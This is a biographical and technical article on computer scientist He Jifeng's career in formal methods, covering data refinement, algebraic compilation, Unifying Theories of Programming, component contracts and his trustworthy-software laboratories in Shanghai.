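# The career of He Jifeng, from formal methods to AI safety

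## From mathematics at Fudan to program proof at Oxford, 1965 to 1989

He Jifeng (何积丰; He is the surname), born in Shanghai in 1943, is a Chinese computer scientist who has spent most of his career on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying what a computer system must do and proving that it does so. He wrote *Unifying Theories of Programming* with the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. *Jifeng He at Oxford and Beyond* (Bowen and Zhu, 2023) treats the book as the most notable product of his Oxford years. The Chinese Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 2005. Since 2017 he has argued that developers must make artificial intelligence trustworthy, and in 2026 he was still calling on them to build formal methods and alignment techniques into it. People who work on AI safety often ask whether anyone could prove that an AI system will behave as intended, as engineers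 have done for some ordinary programs. He helped work out how to construct such proofs decades before he turned to AI, so his career is useful for studying how much of that work carries over.

He graduated in mathematics from Fudan University in Shanghai in 1965, then taught at the city's East China Normal University (ECNU), first as a teaching assistant and later as a lecturer. He spent 1980–81 in California as a visiting scholar. English-language biographies list him at both Stanford and the University of San Francisco, while a Chinese one lists only the latter. None of them lists a doctorate except an honorary one from the University of York in 2009. In 1982, back in Shanghai and not yet known for theory, he led a team that built an office system for handling Chinese characters, one of 38 major research projects of China's State Council. Its core was a relational database for Chinese text,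 and government and other institutions used the system widely.

Hoare met He Jifeng on a visit to China and invited him to Oxford. Most accounts date the move to 1984, but one gives 1983. They also differ on whether and when he left his job at ECNU. In one, he was an instructor there until 1985, while in another he kept his post and became a professor in 1986, though he did most of his work in Oxford.

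The Programming Research Group that He Jifeng joined was small and had strong opinions. When Hoare took it over in 1977, it had two academic staff, including himself. Sufrin's *Teaching at Belfast and Oxford* quotes the publicity for the master's course that Hoare then set up, which promised programs "proved to meet their specification" and a change in programming "from an arcane and error-prone craft into a modern engineering profession". He Jifeng suited the group, as Hoare later recalled him always being glad to take the hardest problems and coming back in a day or two with a proof or a counterexample.

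### Specifications, triples and refinement

A specification states precisely what a program must do, and is separate from the program itself. For a sorting routine, it might require the output to be in ascending order and to contain exactly the items of the input. It does not prescribe a method of sorting. Both requirements are needed, because a routine that always returns an empty list meets the first.

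Programmers usually check a program against its specification by running it on examples, but each test checks only one input. A routine that takes two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Untested inputs may also behave differently from tested ones. For example, a routine that finds the midpoint of two numbers by adding them and halving the sum is right on every small example, but on many machines it fails when the sum exceeds the largest integer the hardware can hold. Testing is even less reliable for programs that make arbitrary choices, because the same input may pass on one run and fail on the next. A proof works from the text of the program and covers every input at once.

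(Most software has got by without proof all the same. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, surveyed engineering practice and credited its success to design reviews, targeted tests and the steady removal of errors from products already in use. That last remedy is no help where the first serious error is already a disaster, and there the argument for proof keeps its force.)

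Hoare had given such proofs their basic form well before He arrived. Hoare (1969) set out to find the axioms and rules of inference that underlie reasoning about programs. The kind of statement they serve to prove now bears the name Hoare triple, usually in the notation {P} program {Q}. It means: if P is true before the program runs, and the program finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For example:

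{x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1}

Replacing x with x + 1 in the right-hand condition proves this, because the result, x + 1 ≥ 1, is equivalent to the left-hand condition, x ≥ 0. The proof assumes that integers have no upper limit. On a machine where adding 1 to the largest integer gives a negative number, the triple fails for that one value of x. For this sort of reason, Hoare warned that the axioms for computer arithmetic must be chosen carefully. The words "and the program finishes" also matter, because a program that loops for ever satisfies every triple, so termination needs its own proof.

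Refinement connects a specification to a program. A description P refines a description Q, written P ⊆ Q ("P is contained in Q"), if Q allows every behaviour of P. For example, a program that always outputs 101 refines the specification "output any prime above 100". *In praise of algebra* (Hoare and van Staden, 2012) explains what the sign means for different kinds of description. It means logical implication between two specifications, and correctness between a program and a specification. Between two programs, it means that P is the same as Q or more deterministic, so a compiler can safely replace Q with P. If P refines Q and Q refines R, then P refines R, so a designer can get from specification to code in many small steps and prove each one separately.

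### Data refinement and its two simulations

Some of those steps are data refinements, which replace an abstract type, such as a set, with a concrete type that the machine can store, such as a list. Hoare had published a method for this in 1972, and the Vienna Development Method, another school of formal specification, had adopted it. The designer defines a function that maps each concrete value to the abstract value it represents, then proves that each concrete operation agrees with its abstract counterpart under that function. The Vienna school also preferred every abstract value to have a concrete representation.

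He's first major result at Oxford relaxed these restrictions. *Data Refinement Refined*, which he wrote with Hoare and Sanders in 1986, let the operations be nondeterministic (free to produce any of several results) and replaced the function with a relation, so that one concrete value could represent several abstract ones. In the paper, a data type has a space of values, an initialisation that sets up a value from the program's other data, a family of operations, and a finalisation that turns the value back into ordinary data. The initialisation, the finalisation and each operation are relations between the state before and the state after, and a semicolon between two relations means that the first is followed by the second. The paper uses only total relations, which give at least one result from every starting state, because otherwise an operation with no results would count as refining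 every other operation.

A concrete type then refines an abstract one if replacing the abstract operations with the concrete ones in every complete program, from initialisation to finalisation, yields a program that refines the original. Only the final results matter, so the internal representations of the two types can differ in any way.

There are infinitely many such programs, and nobody can check them one by one. He and colleagues gave two sets of conditions that a designer can check one operation at a time. Write AI, A and AF for the initialisation, an operation and the finalisation of the abstract type, and CI, C and CF for those of the concrete type. A downward simulation is a relation R from abstract to concrete values, and an upward simulation is a relation S from concrete to abstract values, that satisfy these conditions:

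| | Downward simulation R | Upward simulation S |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | CI ⊆ AI ; R | CI ; S ⊆ AI |
| Each operation | R ; C ⊆ A ; R | C ; S ⊆ S ; A |
| Finalisation | R ; CF ⊆ AF | CF ⊆ S ; AF |

A set of numbers can be stored as a list that may contain repeats. The relation R pairs each set with every list whose entries are exactly its members, so {3, 5} is paired with both [3, 5] and [5, 3, 5]. Both types start empty, and both finish by printing each member once, in ascending order.

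The operation to check is the insertion of a number x. The abstract operation A changes the set s to s ∪ {x}, while the concrete operation C puts x at the front of the list without checking whether it is already there. The downward condition R ; C ⊆ A ; R requires that, for any set s and any list that represents it, the list after the concrete insertion represents s ∪ {x}. This holds for every set, list and number because the new list's entries are x and the old entries, which are the members of s.

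Deletion is easy to get wrong. If the concrete operation deletes only the first copy of x, then taking 5 out of [5, 3, 5] leaves [3, 5], which represents {3, 5}, but the abstract answer is {3}, so the condition fails. Tests on lists without repeats would not reveal the mistake. The programmer can also calculate the loosest concrete operation that satisfies the condition, which is to produce any list whose entries are the old ones other than x, in any order and with any repetition. A year later, in *Prespecification in data refinement*, Hoare, He and Sanders gave two general methods for calculating, from the abstract operation and the simulation, the weakest specification that the concrete operation has to meet.

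It remains to see why conditions on single operations should settle the matter for whole programs. For a program that performs operation 1 and then operation 2, the downward conditions give:

CI ; C₁ ; C₂ ; CF  
⊆ AI ; R ; C₁ ; C₂ ; CF  
⊆ AI ; A₁ ; R ; C₂ ; CF  
⊆ AI ; A₁ ; A₂ ; R ; CF  
⊆ AI ; A₁ ; A₂ ; AF

R comes in at the initialisation, moves right, and leaves an abstract operation behind wherever it passes a concrete one; at the finalisation it disappears. With an upward simulation the same thing happens from the other end, and S travels left. Induction on the structure of the program extends the argument to choices, conditionals and recursion. (The upward rule carries one more condition, that S be finitary: roughly, each concrete value may stand for only finitely many abstract ones. Recursion is what makes this necessary.)

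Both rules are sound, but each misses some correct refinements. Suppose an abstract type picks a secret bit, 0 or 1, at initialisation and reveals it at finalisation, while a concrete type stores nothing and picks the bit only at finalisation. No user could tell them apart. A downward simulation would have to relate some abstract value, say 0, to the blank concrete state. But the program can reveal 1 from the blank state and cannot from the abstract 0, so no downward simulation exists. An upward simulation does exist, because it can relate the blank state to both 0 and 1, and all three conditions hold.

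The upward rule fails on a different kind of case, in which the abstract type has a flag that starts at "off", switches to "on" at the first operation and never affects the output, while the concrete type has no flag. The initialisation condition lets S relate the single concrete state only to "off". The operation condition then requires an abstract state from which the operation leads to "off", and there is none. The downward rule works here, with a simulation that relates both positions of the flag to the one concrete state.

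He and colleagues proved that whenever a concrete type refines an abstract type A, the two rules together are enough to show it, using one upward simulation and one downward simulation. Their proof uses an intermediate type, A*, whose values are in effect sets, each containing all the values that A might hold at that moment. Because each set includes every possibility, the operations of A* are deterministic. The upward simulation between A* and A is membership, which relates a set to each value in it. A* has exactly one state after any given sequence of operations, so pairing that state with every state the concrete type might have reached by the same sequence gives a downward simulation. In the secret bit example, A* begins at {0, 1} and the choice is made only at the end, much as in the concrete type.

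This completeness result was new for nondeterministic programs. Simulations later became the accepted way of checking refinements, including in Z, the specification notation developed at Oxford. The theory is about relations in general, so it also applies to the machine code that a compiler generates, which He began to study in 1989.

### Programs as algebra

The chain of containments above depends on a step that looks too obvious to need a reason: if one part of a sequence gives way to something that refines it, the new sequence refines the old one. In 1987 the Oxford group published the algebra from which such steps follow. Hoare, Hayes and colleagues (1987), in *Laws of programming*, nine authors with He among them, gave a complete set of algebraic laws for a small nondeterministic language devised by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Write P ; Q for "do P, then Q" and P ∪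 Q for a program that may do either. Two of the laws are:

(P ; Q) ; R = P ; (Q ; R)

P ; (Q ∪ R) = (P ; Q) ∪ (P ; R)

The first means that the grouping of a sequence makes no difference. The second restates the point about the secret bit, that a choice made after P is equivalent to one made before it. Read from right to left, it also lets a programmer replace two copies of P with one and be certain that nothing else has changed.

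The obvious step, that P ; Q refines P ; R whenever Q refines R, can now be proved. Q refines R when Q ∪ R = R, because adding Q's behaviours to R's adds nothing. Then P ; R = P ; (Q ∪ R) = (P ; Q) ∪ (P ; R), so P ; Q refines P ; R by the same definition. The proof doesn't depend on what P, Q and R do. Loops and recursion can be treated in the same way, as fixed points, which are solutions of equations. The loop "while b do P" is a solution X of the equation X = (if b then P ; X, else do nothing), because when b is true, running the loop means running P once and then running the loop again.

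Hoare and van Staden stress that the letters in these laws can stand for specifications as well as programs, so a designer can write a formula that is part requirement and part code and calculate until only code is left. They also point out that the laws are symmetric under time reversal, meaning that reversing the order of every sequence in a law gives another law. He's two simulations have the same symmetry. Reversing each composition in the downward column of the table and exchanging initialisation with finalisation gives the upward column.

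The algebra cannot show that a proposed equation is false. Hoare and van Staden note that this requires a model, a definite account of what programs are, in which to look for a counterexample. The relations from the data refinement work can serve as this model. For example, P ; Q does not always equal Q ; P, because if P is x := 0 and Q is x := 1, then P ; Q leaves x at 1 and Q ; P leaves it at 0.

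## Provably correct systems and the unified theory of programming, 1989 to 1998

A proof that a program meets its specification covers only the source code, so the program can still fail because of a fault in the compiler or the chip. From 1989 He Jifeng worked on this problem in ProCoS ("Provably Correct Systems"), a European research effort to extend proof from requirements down to compiled code and hardware.

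*Experiences from the European ProCoS Projects* (Bowen, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Hoare's stay at Computational Logic Inc. in Austin, Texas. J Moore and others there had proved a chain of translations correct, from a small Pascal-like language through assembly and machine language down to logic gates. They did all the proofs with their own theorem prover, which they had tested at length but never proved correct. Hoare and the Danish computer scientist Dines Bjørner wanted to give such a chain firmer mathematical foundations by proving even the rewriting rules that a prover takes for granted.

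In November 1987 Hoare wrote the central problem in Bjørner's notebook. Given a programming language and a notation for chip designs, each with a mathematical account of behaviour, the task was to find one chip and one translation from programs to code such that, for every program, the chip loaded with the translated code behaves only as the program's meaning allows. Bjørner showed the page again at a reunion in 2015, and Hoare added "I'm still trying to understand this" underneath.

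The European research programme ESPRIT paid for the work. The Technical University of Denmark led the first project, from May 1989 to February 1992, with groups at Oxford, Kiel, Oldenburg, Aarhus, Manchester and Royal Holloway. Oxford led a second project from 1992 to 1995 with the Danish, Kiel and Oldenburg groups, and a working group of 25 universities and companies continued until 1997. *Provably correct systems*, by He, Hoare and colleagues, surveys the methods level by level, from requirements and control design through programs to compilation. The standard example was the controller of a gas burner. The burner's safety depends on how long gas escapes unburnt, so Zhou Chaochen, Hoare and Anders Ravn invented a logic for such requirements, the Duration Calculus, which was not part of the original proposal.

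### Compiling by algebra

Most of He's work in the project was on the compiler, which translated a small subset of Occam, a language for parallel programs, into machine code for the Transputer, the microprocessor Occam was meant for. The method built on the algebraic laws the Oxford group had published in 1987. It treated each machine instruction as an assignment to the machine's registers, so source and machine code belonged to one language and the same laws applied to both.

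For example, suppose a processor has a single working register, A. To carry out x := y + z, it loads y into A, adds z, and stores the result in x:

A := y ; A := A + z ; x := A

Two successive assignments to the same variable merge into one, so the first two instructions are equal to A := y + z. Next, A := y + z ; x := A is equal to x := y + z ; A := x, because either way both variables end up holding the sum. The source program has no variable A, so A's final value does not matter. Another law removes an assignment to a variable that is about to go out of use, so A := x can be dropped. This leaves x := y + z, the statement the compiler started from.

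This result is an equation, but compiled code only has to refine the source program. For example, if the language leaves open what happens when a sum is too large for the machine, the compiled code may implement any one behaviour.

Jumps and loops take more work. He developed a "normal form" to handle them with Hoare and Augusto Sampaio, one of Hoare's doctoral students. It describes the running machine as a program too, a loop that repeatedly executes the instruction at the current address. The compiler's designer then proves one theorem for each construct of the source language, showing how to reduce it to such a loop. Refining a part of a program refines the whole, so these few theorems cover every program in the language.

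Hoare and He also wrote the compiler's specification as a set of rules stating which code correctly implements which source text, a form very close to a logic program. Jonathan Bowen, a colleague at Oxford, translated the rules into Prolog, which runs logical rules directly, and so produced a prototype compiler. Because Prolog can also search such rules backwards, he obtained a decompiler as well.

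He Jifeng later added recursion to the source language, and in the second project he turned to hardware. Ian Page at Oxford had been compiling Occam-like programs straight into circuits on programmable chips, with no processor in between. He Jifeng developed a more formal version of this method, using the same algebraic approach to show that the circuit implements the program. His book *Provably Correct Systems* (1995) covers models of communicating languages and the design of optimising compilers.

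The Kiel group found that correct translation rules are not enough, because the compiler is itself a program, and whatever compiles it may introduce errors. They therefore built the compiler in stages and worked out which proofs each stage relied on. The languages were small, though, and ProCoS did not require a machine to check every proof. The project had started from unease about an unverified prover, but relying on a hand proof means trusting the mathematicians instead. Bowen and colleagues contrast ProCoS with Verisoft, a German project of 2003 to 2010 that took on far more complex components than the Texan group had and required tool support.

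### Programs as predicates

ProCoS needed one notation for timing requirements, another for communicating processes, and others for programs and circuits. Each had its own semantics, the mathematical account of what its expressions mean. Across computer science, functional, parallel, logical and real-time programming also had separate theories, and a theorem from one did not carry over to another. The theories also differed in style. Hoare explained in *Unified Theories of Programming* that a denotational theory relates a program to its observable behaviour, an algebraic theory gives equations between programs, and an operational theory describes the steps of a possible machine. *Unifying Theories of Programming* (1998), the book that Hoare and He had worked on for about ten years, puts all of these into one framework, now known as UTP.

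In UTP a program is a predicate, a statement that is true or false of what someone can observe. The simplest observations are the values of the variables before and after a run. If x is a variable's initial value and x' is its final value, then the program x := x + 1 is the predicate x' = x + 1, together with y' = y for every other variable y. A specification is also a predicate, such as x' > x, which requires x to increase. A program refines a specification if the program's predicate implies the specification's for all values of the variables.

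The program x := x + 1 refines the specification x' > x because substituting x' = x + 1 into the specification gives x + 1 > x, which is true for every number. The program x := 2x does not refine it, because substituting x' = 2x gives 2x > x, which is false when x is 0.

Operations on programs become operations of logic. A free choice between P and Q is "P or Q". The sequence P ; Q means that P can take x to some intermediate value x₀, and Q can take x₀ to x'. Requirements combine with "and", and a program meets two requirements exactly when it meets each of them.

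### Endless loops

This simple version fails for programs that never finish. A loop that does nothing for ever is defined by the equation X = X. Every predicate solves this equation, so Hoare and He have to choose one. They choose the weakest, "true", which allows any behaviour. The strongest, "false", implies every predicate, so choosing it would mean that an endless loop refines every specification.

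That choice has a strange consequence, which Woodcock and Cavalcanti, in *A Tutorial Introduction to Designs in Unifying Theories of Programming*, work out. Let x be the only variable, and follow the endless loop with the assignment x := 3:

true ; x := 3  
= there is an x₀ such that true and x' = 3  
= (x' = 3)

The last line is x := 3, as though the program had recovered from an endless loop. This happens because the sequence allows any intermediate value x₀, and the assignment then overwrites it. The predicate "true" allows every final value but cannot express that there may be no final value.

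Hoare and He add two more observations. The variable ok is true if the program has started, and ok' is true if it has finished. They are not variables that a programmer can use in code. A design, written P ⊢ Q, is then the predicate

(ok ∧ P) ⇒ (ok' ∧ Q)

In words, if the program starts in a state where P is true, it finishes, and Q is then true. The assignment x := 3 becomes true ⊢ x' = 3, which is short for ok ⇒ (ok' ∧ x' = 3). The endless loop is still "true", but it now leaves ok' open as well as x'. The sequence becomes:

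true ; (true ⊢ x' = 3)  
= there are ok₀ and x₀ such that ok₀ ⇒ (ok' ∧ x' = 3)  
= true

The last step holds because ok₀ can be false, which makes the implication true whatever ok' and x' are. This is the case where the loop never finishes, so the assignment never starts. An endless loop followed by anything is now correctly treated as an endless loop.

A design works like a contract. For example, y ≠ 0 ⊢ x' = x div y requires a program to divide x by y, but only if y is not zero. A program that also returns 0 when y is zero refines this design, because a refinement may accept more starting states but must still produce the required result in the original ones. Designs also fix a problem with Hoare triples, which every endless loop used to satisfy. Woodcock and Cavalcanti redefine {p} program {r} to mean that the program refines the design p ⊢ r', where r' is r applied to the final values.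 An endless loop then satisfies a triple only if no starting state meets p.

### Healthiness conditions

Many predicates on ok, ok', x and x' describe nothing that a program could do. UTP excludes them with healthiness conditions, and the two main ones for designs are:

- **H1:** R = (ok ⇒ R). Nothing can be observed before the program starts. The predicate x' = 0 fails H1, because it fixes a final value even for a program that never started.
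- **H2:** if R is true with ok' false, it is also true with ok' true. A specification may allow a program to run for ever but cannot demand it. The predicate ok ⇒ ¬ok' passes H1 but fails H2.

The predicates that pass both tests are exactly the designs. For any predicate R that passes both, let R₀ be R with ok' set to false, and R₁ be R with ok' set to true. By H2, R₀ implies R₁, so once the program has started, R is equivalent to R₀ ∨ (ok' ∧ R₁), which is the same as ¬R₀ ⇒ (ok' ∧ R₁). H1 adds the condition that the program has started, which gives the design ¬R₀ ⊢ R₁. Its precondition, ¬R₀, is true when running for ever would violate R.

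A design can satisfy H1 and H2 and still be impossible to build. For example, the design true ⊢ false requires a program to finish in an impossible state, and it refines every specification. A further condition, H4, excludes such "miracles" by requiring at least one final observation for every initial one.

*UTP by Example* (Woodcock and Foster, 2017) applies the same recipe outside computing, to a gas that obeys Boyle's law. The variables are pressure p, volume V and temperature k, in units that make k equal to pV. The healthiness function keeps p and V and recalculates k, so a state with p = 10, V = 5 and k = 100 becomes one with k = 50. Applying the function again changes nothing, and the healthy predicates are those that it leaves unchanged.

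### Linking theories

UTP covers a new kind of programming by adding observations and healthiness conditions. A cash machine's software should run indefinitely, so its final values are of little use in describing it. For communicating processes, the theory adds a trace, tr, which lists the inputs and outputs so far, and a flag, wait, which is true while the process is waiting for its surroundings. One healthiness condition requires the later trace, tr', to begin with the earlier one, tr, because a process can add to its history but not erase it. In *A Tutorial Introduction to CSP in Unifying Theories of Programming*, Cavalcanti and Woodcock combine this theory with designs to give a meaning to CSP, Hoare's language of communicating processes.

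Galois connections link one theory to another. Each is a pair of translations, one in each direction, that agree about refinement. For a simple example, leave waiting and termination aside. Let F translate a process into a sequential program by forgetting its trace and keeping what it does to x. Let G translate a sequential specification into a specification for processes by adding only that the trace cannot lose events. Write ⊆ for "refines", as before. Then for every process P and sequential specification S:

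F(P) ⊆ S exactly when P ⊆ G(S)

Both sides require P's effect on x to satisfy S, whatever P communicates. Suppose a process adds 1 to x and sends out the result. F turns it into x' = x + 1, which refines x' > x by the check above. By the connection, the process then refines G(x' > x), with no further proof, so a result in one theory carries over to the other. F discards what the process sent, so the translation cannot be used to prove anything about the output. Woodcock and Foster note that such links are often approximations.

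### Origins, use and criticism

The idea that a program is a predicate came from Eric Hehner of the University of Toronto. In *Halting According to aPToP*, Hehner (2019) recounts that he suggested in 1976 that programs could express their own meaning directly, but a referee had the suggestion removed from the published paper. Hehner returned to the idea in 1981, and it became "predicative programming". He and Hoare wrote together on communicating processes in the early 1980s, before He Jifeng reached Oxford. Woodcock and Foster credit Hehner's work as the origin of UTP, and the proceedings of the first UTP symposium, in 2006, open with a paper by him.

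Hehner (1998), however, argued in *Specifications, Programs, and Total Correctness* that a specification should be a single true-or-false expression rather than, for instance, a pair of predicates. A design looks like a pair but abbreviates a single predicate, so Hehner's approach and the unified theory actually differ over termination. Hehner preferred to treat running time as one more variable, which is infinite for an endless loop. The argument for this is that a promise to finish eventually, with no time limit, is worth little because no customer can ever show that a program has broken it. Using ok and ok' instead lets a designer determine whether a program finishes without first working out how long it takes.

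Many other researchers took up UTP. Its symposium met for the seventh time in Porto in 2019, and Ribeiro and Sampaio dedicated the proceedings, *Unifying Theories of Programming* (2019), to Hoare for his 85th birthday. Woodcock and Foster list UTP theories of the hardware language Verilog, a version of Java for safety-critical systems and the modelling tool Simulink, among many others. In 2026, Bowen and colleagues counted UTP and the Duration Calculus among the most important and enduring results of ProCoS. They took part in the projects and are hardly neutral, but the number of later theories by people outside the projects supports their view. Industry was slower to adopt formal methods in general. Hoare admitted in 1995, while still working on the book with He, that programs had grown well beyond the size that formal methods could comfortably handle.

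UTP takes a lot of work to use. Each new theory needs its own observations and healthiness conditions, and a change to the basic definitions can invalidate finished proofs. When Woodcock and Cavalcanti move from plain predicates to designs, for example, they have to prove the laws of assignment again. Hoare and He later looked for a simplification, and in *Unifying theories of healthiness condition* they found that a single condition was enough for all the kinds of programming they had examined, although its definition uses constructions from category theory that few programmers know.

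Woodcock and Foster answer that the work can be shared. They compare UTP to a supermarket, where the designer of a new language picks ready-made theories that fit together. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof, also do much of the work. In *Unifying Theories of Programming in Isabelle*, Foster and Woodcock put the theories of relations and designs into the proof assistant Isabelle, and others have used Coq. In *Heterogeneous Semantics and Unifying Theories*, Woodcock, Foster and Butterfield use Isabelle for robots and similar systems, which need more than one kind of model because they mix digital control, continuous motion and networks. ProCoS faced much the same problem with its gas burner. Bowen was still working on UTP with colleagues in Shanghai in 2026.

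*Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) raises an objection that better tools do not answer. It credits the approach with fruitful mathematics but calls its notion of specification "impoverished" because it covers only trace properties, which are requirements that can be judged one run at a time. Secrecy cannot be judged that way. Suppose a specification lets a program output any number. A program that always outputs the user's password, stored as a number, refines it, because each run on its own is allowed. The leak shows only when someone compares runs with different passwords. Researchers had built UTP theories of confidentiality by 2019, but the basic definition of refinement does not protect secrets.

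### Hoare and He

In a tribute that Bowen and Zhu quote, Hoare wrote that "all the effective research was conducted by Jifeng", who formalised the definitions, chose the axioms and proved the theorems. Hoare discussed the aims with him and wrote much of the English prose. Co-authors tend to be generous in tributes, and the aims mattered a good deal in a book meant to unify a field. But Jim Woodcock, who has worked on UTP for decades, also rates He's contribution as at least equal to Hoare's.

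The two spoke together in London in 2018, at an event for the book's twentieth anniversary. Hoare died on 5 March 2026, aged 92.

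## Macau, Shanghai and the Academy of Sciences, 1998 to 2016

He Jifeng left Oxford in 1998, the year his book with Hoare came out, to become a senior research fellow at the United Nations University's International Institute for Software Technology in Macau. Dines Bjørner, who had planned ProCoS with Hoare, had been the institute's first director. Over the next seven years He Jifeng moved his work back to ECNU in Shanghai, and his posts overlapped:

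| Post | Start | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Professor, ECNU | 1986 | One English-language biography |
| Professor, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 1996 | The same biography only |
| Senior research fellow, Macau | 1998 | Several accounts agree |
| Dean of ECNU's software institute | 2001 or 2002 | A Chinese biography gives 2001, the university 2002 |
| Lifetime professor, ECNU | 2002 | The Chinese biography only |
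| Full return to Shanghai | 2005 | Two accounts agree |
| Dean of ECNU's merged computing school | 2016 | The Chinese biography only |

The dates are compatible if he held the two chairs while working mostly abroad. East China Normal University (ECNU) dates the founding of its software institute to January 2002 and names him as its first dean, so he may have taken the job in 2001, while the university was still setting the institute up. He would then have been dean for about three years before he left Macau. In slides on the website of BCS, the British professional body for computing, Bowen and Zhu date his time in Macau to 1998–2005 and his time at ECNU to 2005–2019, so Shanghai probably became his main place of work in 2005. He also became an honorary professor at Shanghai Normal University in December 2009.

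### Contracts for components

Programmers usually build much of a large system from ready-made components, often written by other people. In *A Model of Component-Based Programming*, Chen, He and colleagues argue that a theory of such systems must let an outsider combine components, or replace one with another, without looking inside them. He Jifeng's main research in this period was on a theory of this kind, rCOS ("Refinement of Component and Object Systems"). His collaborators included Zhiming Liu, who led the rCOS group in Macau, and Xiaoshan Li of the University of Macau.

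In rCOS, a component's interface lists the methods (operations) it provides and those it requires from other components. A contract adds a description of what each method does. *A Framework for Automated and Certified Refinement Steps* (2011) explains that programmers specify each method as a design, written P ⊢ Q in the unified theory, where P is what the caller must ensure and Q is what the method then achieves.

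For example, a railway might have a component that records which sections of track are in use. Call the set of these sections busy. The component provides two methods:

free(s): true ⊢ r' = (s ∉ busy) ∧ busy' = busy

reserve(s): s ∉ busy ⊢ busy' = busy ∪ {s}

The first design sets r to true if section s is free and to false otherwise, without changing the record. The second, which the caller may use only when s is free, adds s to the record. Neither specifies how the component stores the set.

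A second component controls the signals. When a train asks to enter section s, it runs this code:

free(s) ; if r then (reserve(s) ; light := green) else light := red

The signal programmer wants to prove that a train gets a green light only if the section was free, and that the section is then reserved. The two designs are enough to prove this. After free(s), r is true exactly when s is not in busy. The code therefore calls reserve(s) only when its precondition holds, so the call finishes with s in the record, and the light turns green. Otherwise, the light turns red and the record stays the same. Without the check, the proof would fail at reserve(s), because the contract gives no guarantee for a section already in use.

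Meanwhile, the makers of the track record prove that their code refines the two designs. They can store the set as a list or as one bit per section, and justify either choice with the simulations from He Jifeng's 1986 work. Since refining a part refines the whole, the two proofs together cover the assembled system. If the makers later switch from a list to bits, they need to redo only their own proof. The number of proofs saved grows quickly with the number of components. Ten components with two versions each can make 1,024 different systems, but twenty proofs, one per version, cover them all.

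This reasoning assumes that nothing else changes the record between the two calls. If two signal components share the record, both can call free(s) before either calls reserve(s). Both will then find the section free, and two trains could get a green light for it. To prevent this, a contract also needs an interaction protocol, which restricts the order of calls, for example by making one request finish before the next begins. He, Li and Liu count protocols among the field's basic concepts in *Component-Based Software Engineering*. But Liu, He and Li (2004) dealt only with interfaces and the effects of methods, and left the refinement of protocols to future work.

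In *rCOS*, He, Li and Liu (2006) extended the unified theory to object-oriented programs, which group data and methods into classes that can inherit from one another. They gave rules for both the behaviour and the structure of a program. For instance, a programmer can use such rules to move a method that two classes share into a common parent class, knowing that the program will still behave the same way.

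Objects make proofs harder because two variables can refer to the same object, so a change made through one also affects the other. Liu, Morisset and Wang therefore represented a program's state as a graph of objects instead of a list of values. Their tool worked out which statements needed proof and passed them to Isabelle. *A Framework for Automated and Certified Refinement Steps* also automated some of the proof writing, so rCOS gained the machine checking that ProCoS had not required. Liu and others tried rCOS on the Common Component Modelling Example, a shared test case for such methods, and concluded that rCOS could fit into an ordinary design process. However, they were testing their own method on a sample system, which is weaker evidence than a company using it to develop a product.

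### The 2005 election and his awards

In December 2005 the Chinese Academy of Sciences elected He Jifeng an academician. The Academy's list of new members, *2005年新当选的中国科学院院士名单* (2006), shows that it chose 51 people, six of them in information technology, from 295 candidates. The list gives his field as computer software and theory but gives no reasons for the elections. The timing suggests that the Academy was recognising his theoretical work from Oxford and Macau, since his laboratories and the main national programme on trustworthy software came later.

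Beijing Review (2014) describes the title of academician as the highest national honour for a scientist in China. Members hold it for life and belong to the Academic Divisions of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which the Academy's *History* calls the state's highest advisory body on science and technology. The divisions organise advice on development plans, major decisions and strategy for whole disciplines. According to CERNET's *Sciences academy announces 51 new academicians* (2005), the Academy's president, Lu Yongxiang, said when the 2005 election was announced that the new members should advise policy-makers as well as continue their research.

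He Jifeng later served as a vice-chair of the standing committee of the Academy's information division, according to the Chinese biography, which also lists him as a vice-chair of Shanghai's Association for Science and Technology. Academicians have more of an advisory role than decision-making power, and there were 707 of them in 2005, so he probably had more direct influence on research through the programmes he led.

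The Chinese biography lists He as the sole recipient of a second-class State Natural Science Award and a first-class Shanghai award for scientific and technological progress, but gives no year for either. It also lists several teaching honours, including the title of Shanghai "meritorious educator" (教育功臣). His largest award with a known year is Shanghai's special prize for scientific and technological progress for 2019. He was the first-named recipient, and the prize recognised work on the safety of control software in major industrial equipment.

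### Two meanings of 可信计算

From 2007, nearly all his posts and projects had the word 可信 in their names. It can mean "trustworthy" or "trusted", and 可信计算 is the Chinese name for two different fields.

The Chinese term 可信计算 is used for two fields. One is trusted computing, a hardware-based security technology. As a computer starts, a protected chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software that loads, and anyone who knows the correct fingerprints can then detect tampering. According to Beijing University of Technology, work in this field by Shen Changxiang's team has led to a series of national standards. The other is He Jifeng's field, which concerns whether the software was correct in the first place. In 2014 ECNU held a 可信计算 forum at which the Dutch computer scientist Jos Baeten spoke on the theory of computability.

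The Ariane 5 rocket exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996 because its software failed while converting a number from one format to another. A security chip could have confirmed that the rocket was running the approved software, but it would not have prevented the explosion because the error was in that software.

The two fields overlap because the security technology also has to be correct. Researchers in the national programme on trustworthy software found a security weakness in the interface of TPM 2.0, the international standard for such chips, and their finding contributed to a revision of the standard.

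### Laboratories, cars and railways

He Jifeng directed the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Trustworthy Computing, which the city approved in November 2007. The laboratory's work covers theory, tools for building trustworthy software, and applications in fields such as aerospace and finance, according to East China Normal University's *National Engineering Research Center for Trustworthy Embedded Software (under construction)*.

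One of its results was ORIENTAIS, an operating system for the small computers that control parts of a car. It follows OSEK/VDX, a standard for car software, and has about 8,000 lines of C and 60 lines of assembler. The standard is written in ordinary language, so Shi, He and colleagues (2012), in *ORIENTAIS*, first turned it into a formal specification. They then used machine checking to prove that the functions the system offers to other programs strictly follow this specification. The proof covers real code of a useful size, but it cannot show that the specification captures the standard's intended meaning, which people have to judge by reading the two side by side.

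He was chief scientist of the National Engineering Research Center for Trustworthy Embedded Software, which was meant to bring such methods to industry. Embedded software runs inside equipment such as brakes or satellites. The Ministry of Science and Technology approved the centre in 2013, and ECNU founded it with the 32nd Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company. The institute contributed its embedded operating system, Reworks, and the university its methods of modelling, measurement and testing. The university says the results have been used in areas including rail, cars, nuclear power control and military electronics, but it does not name particular systems.

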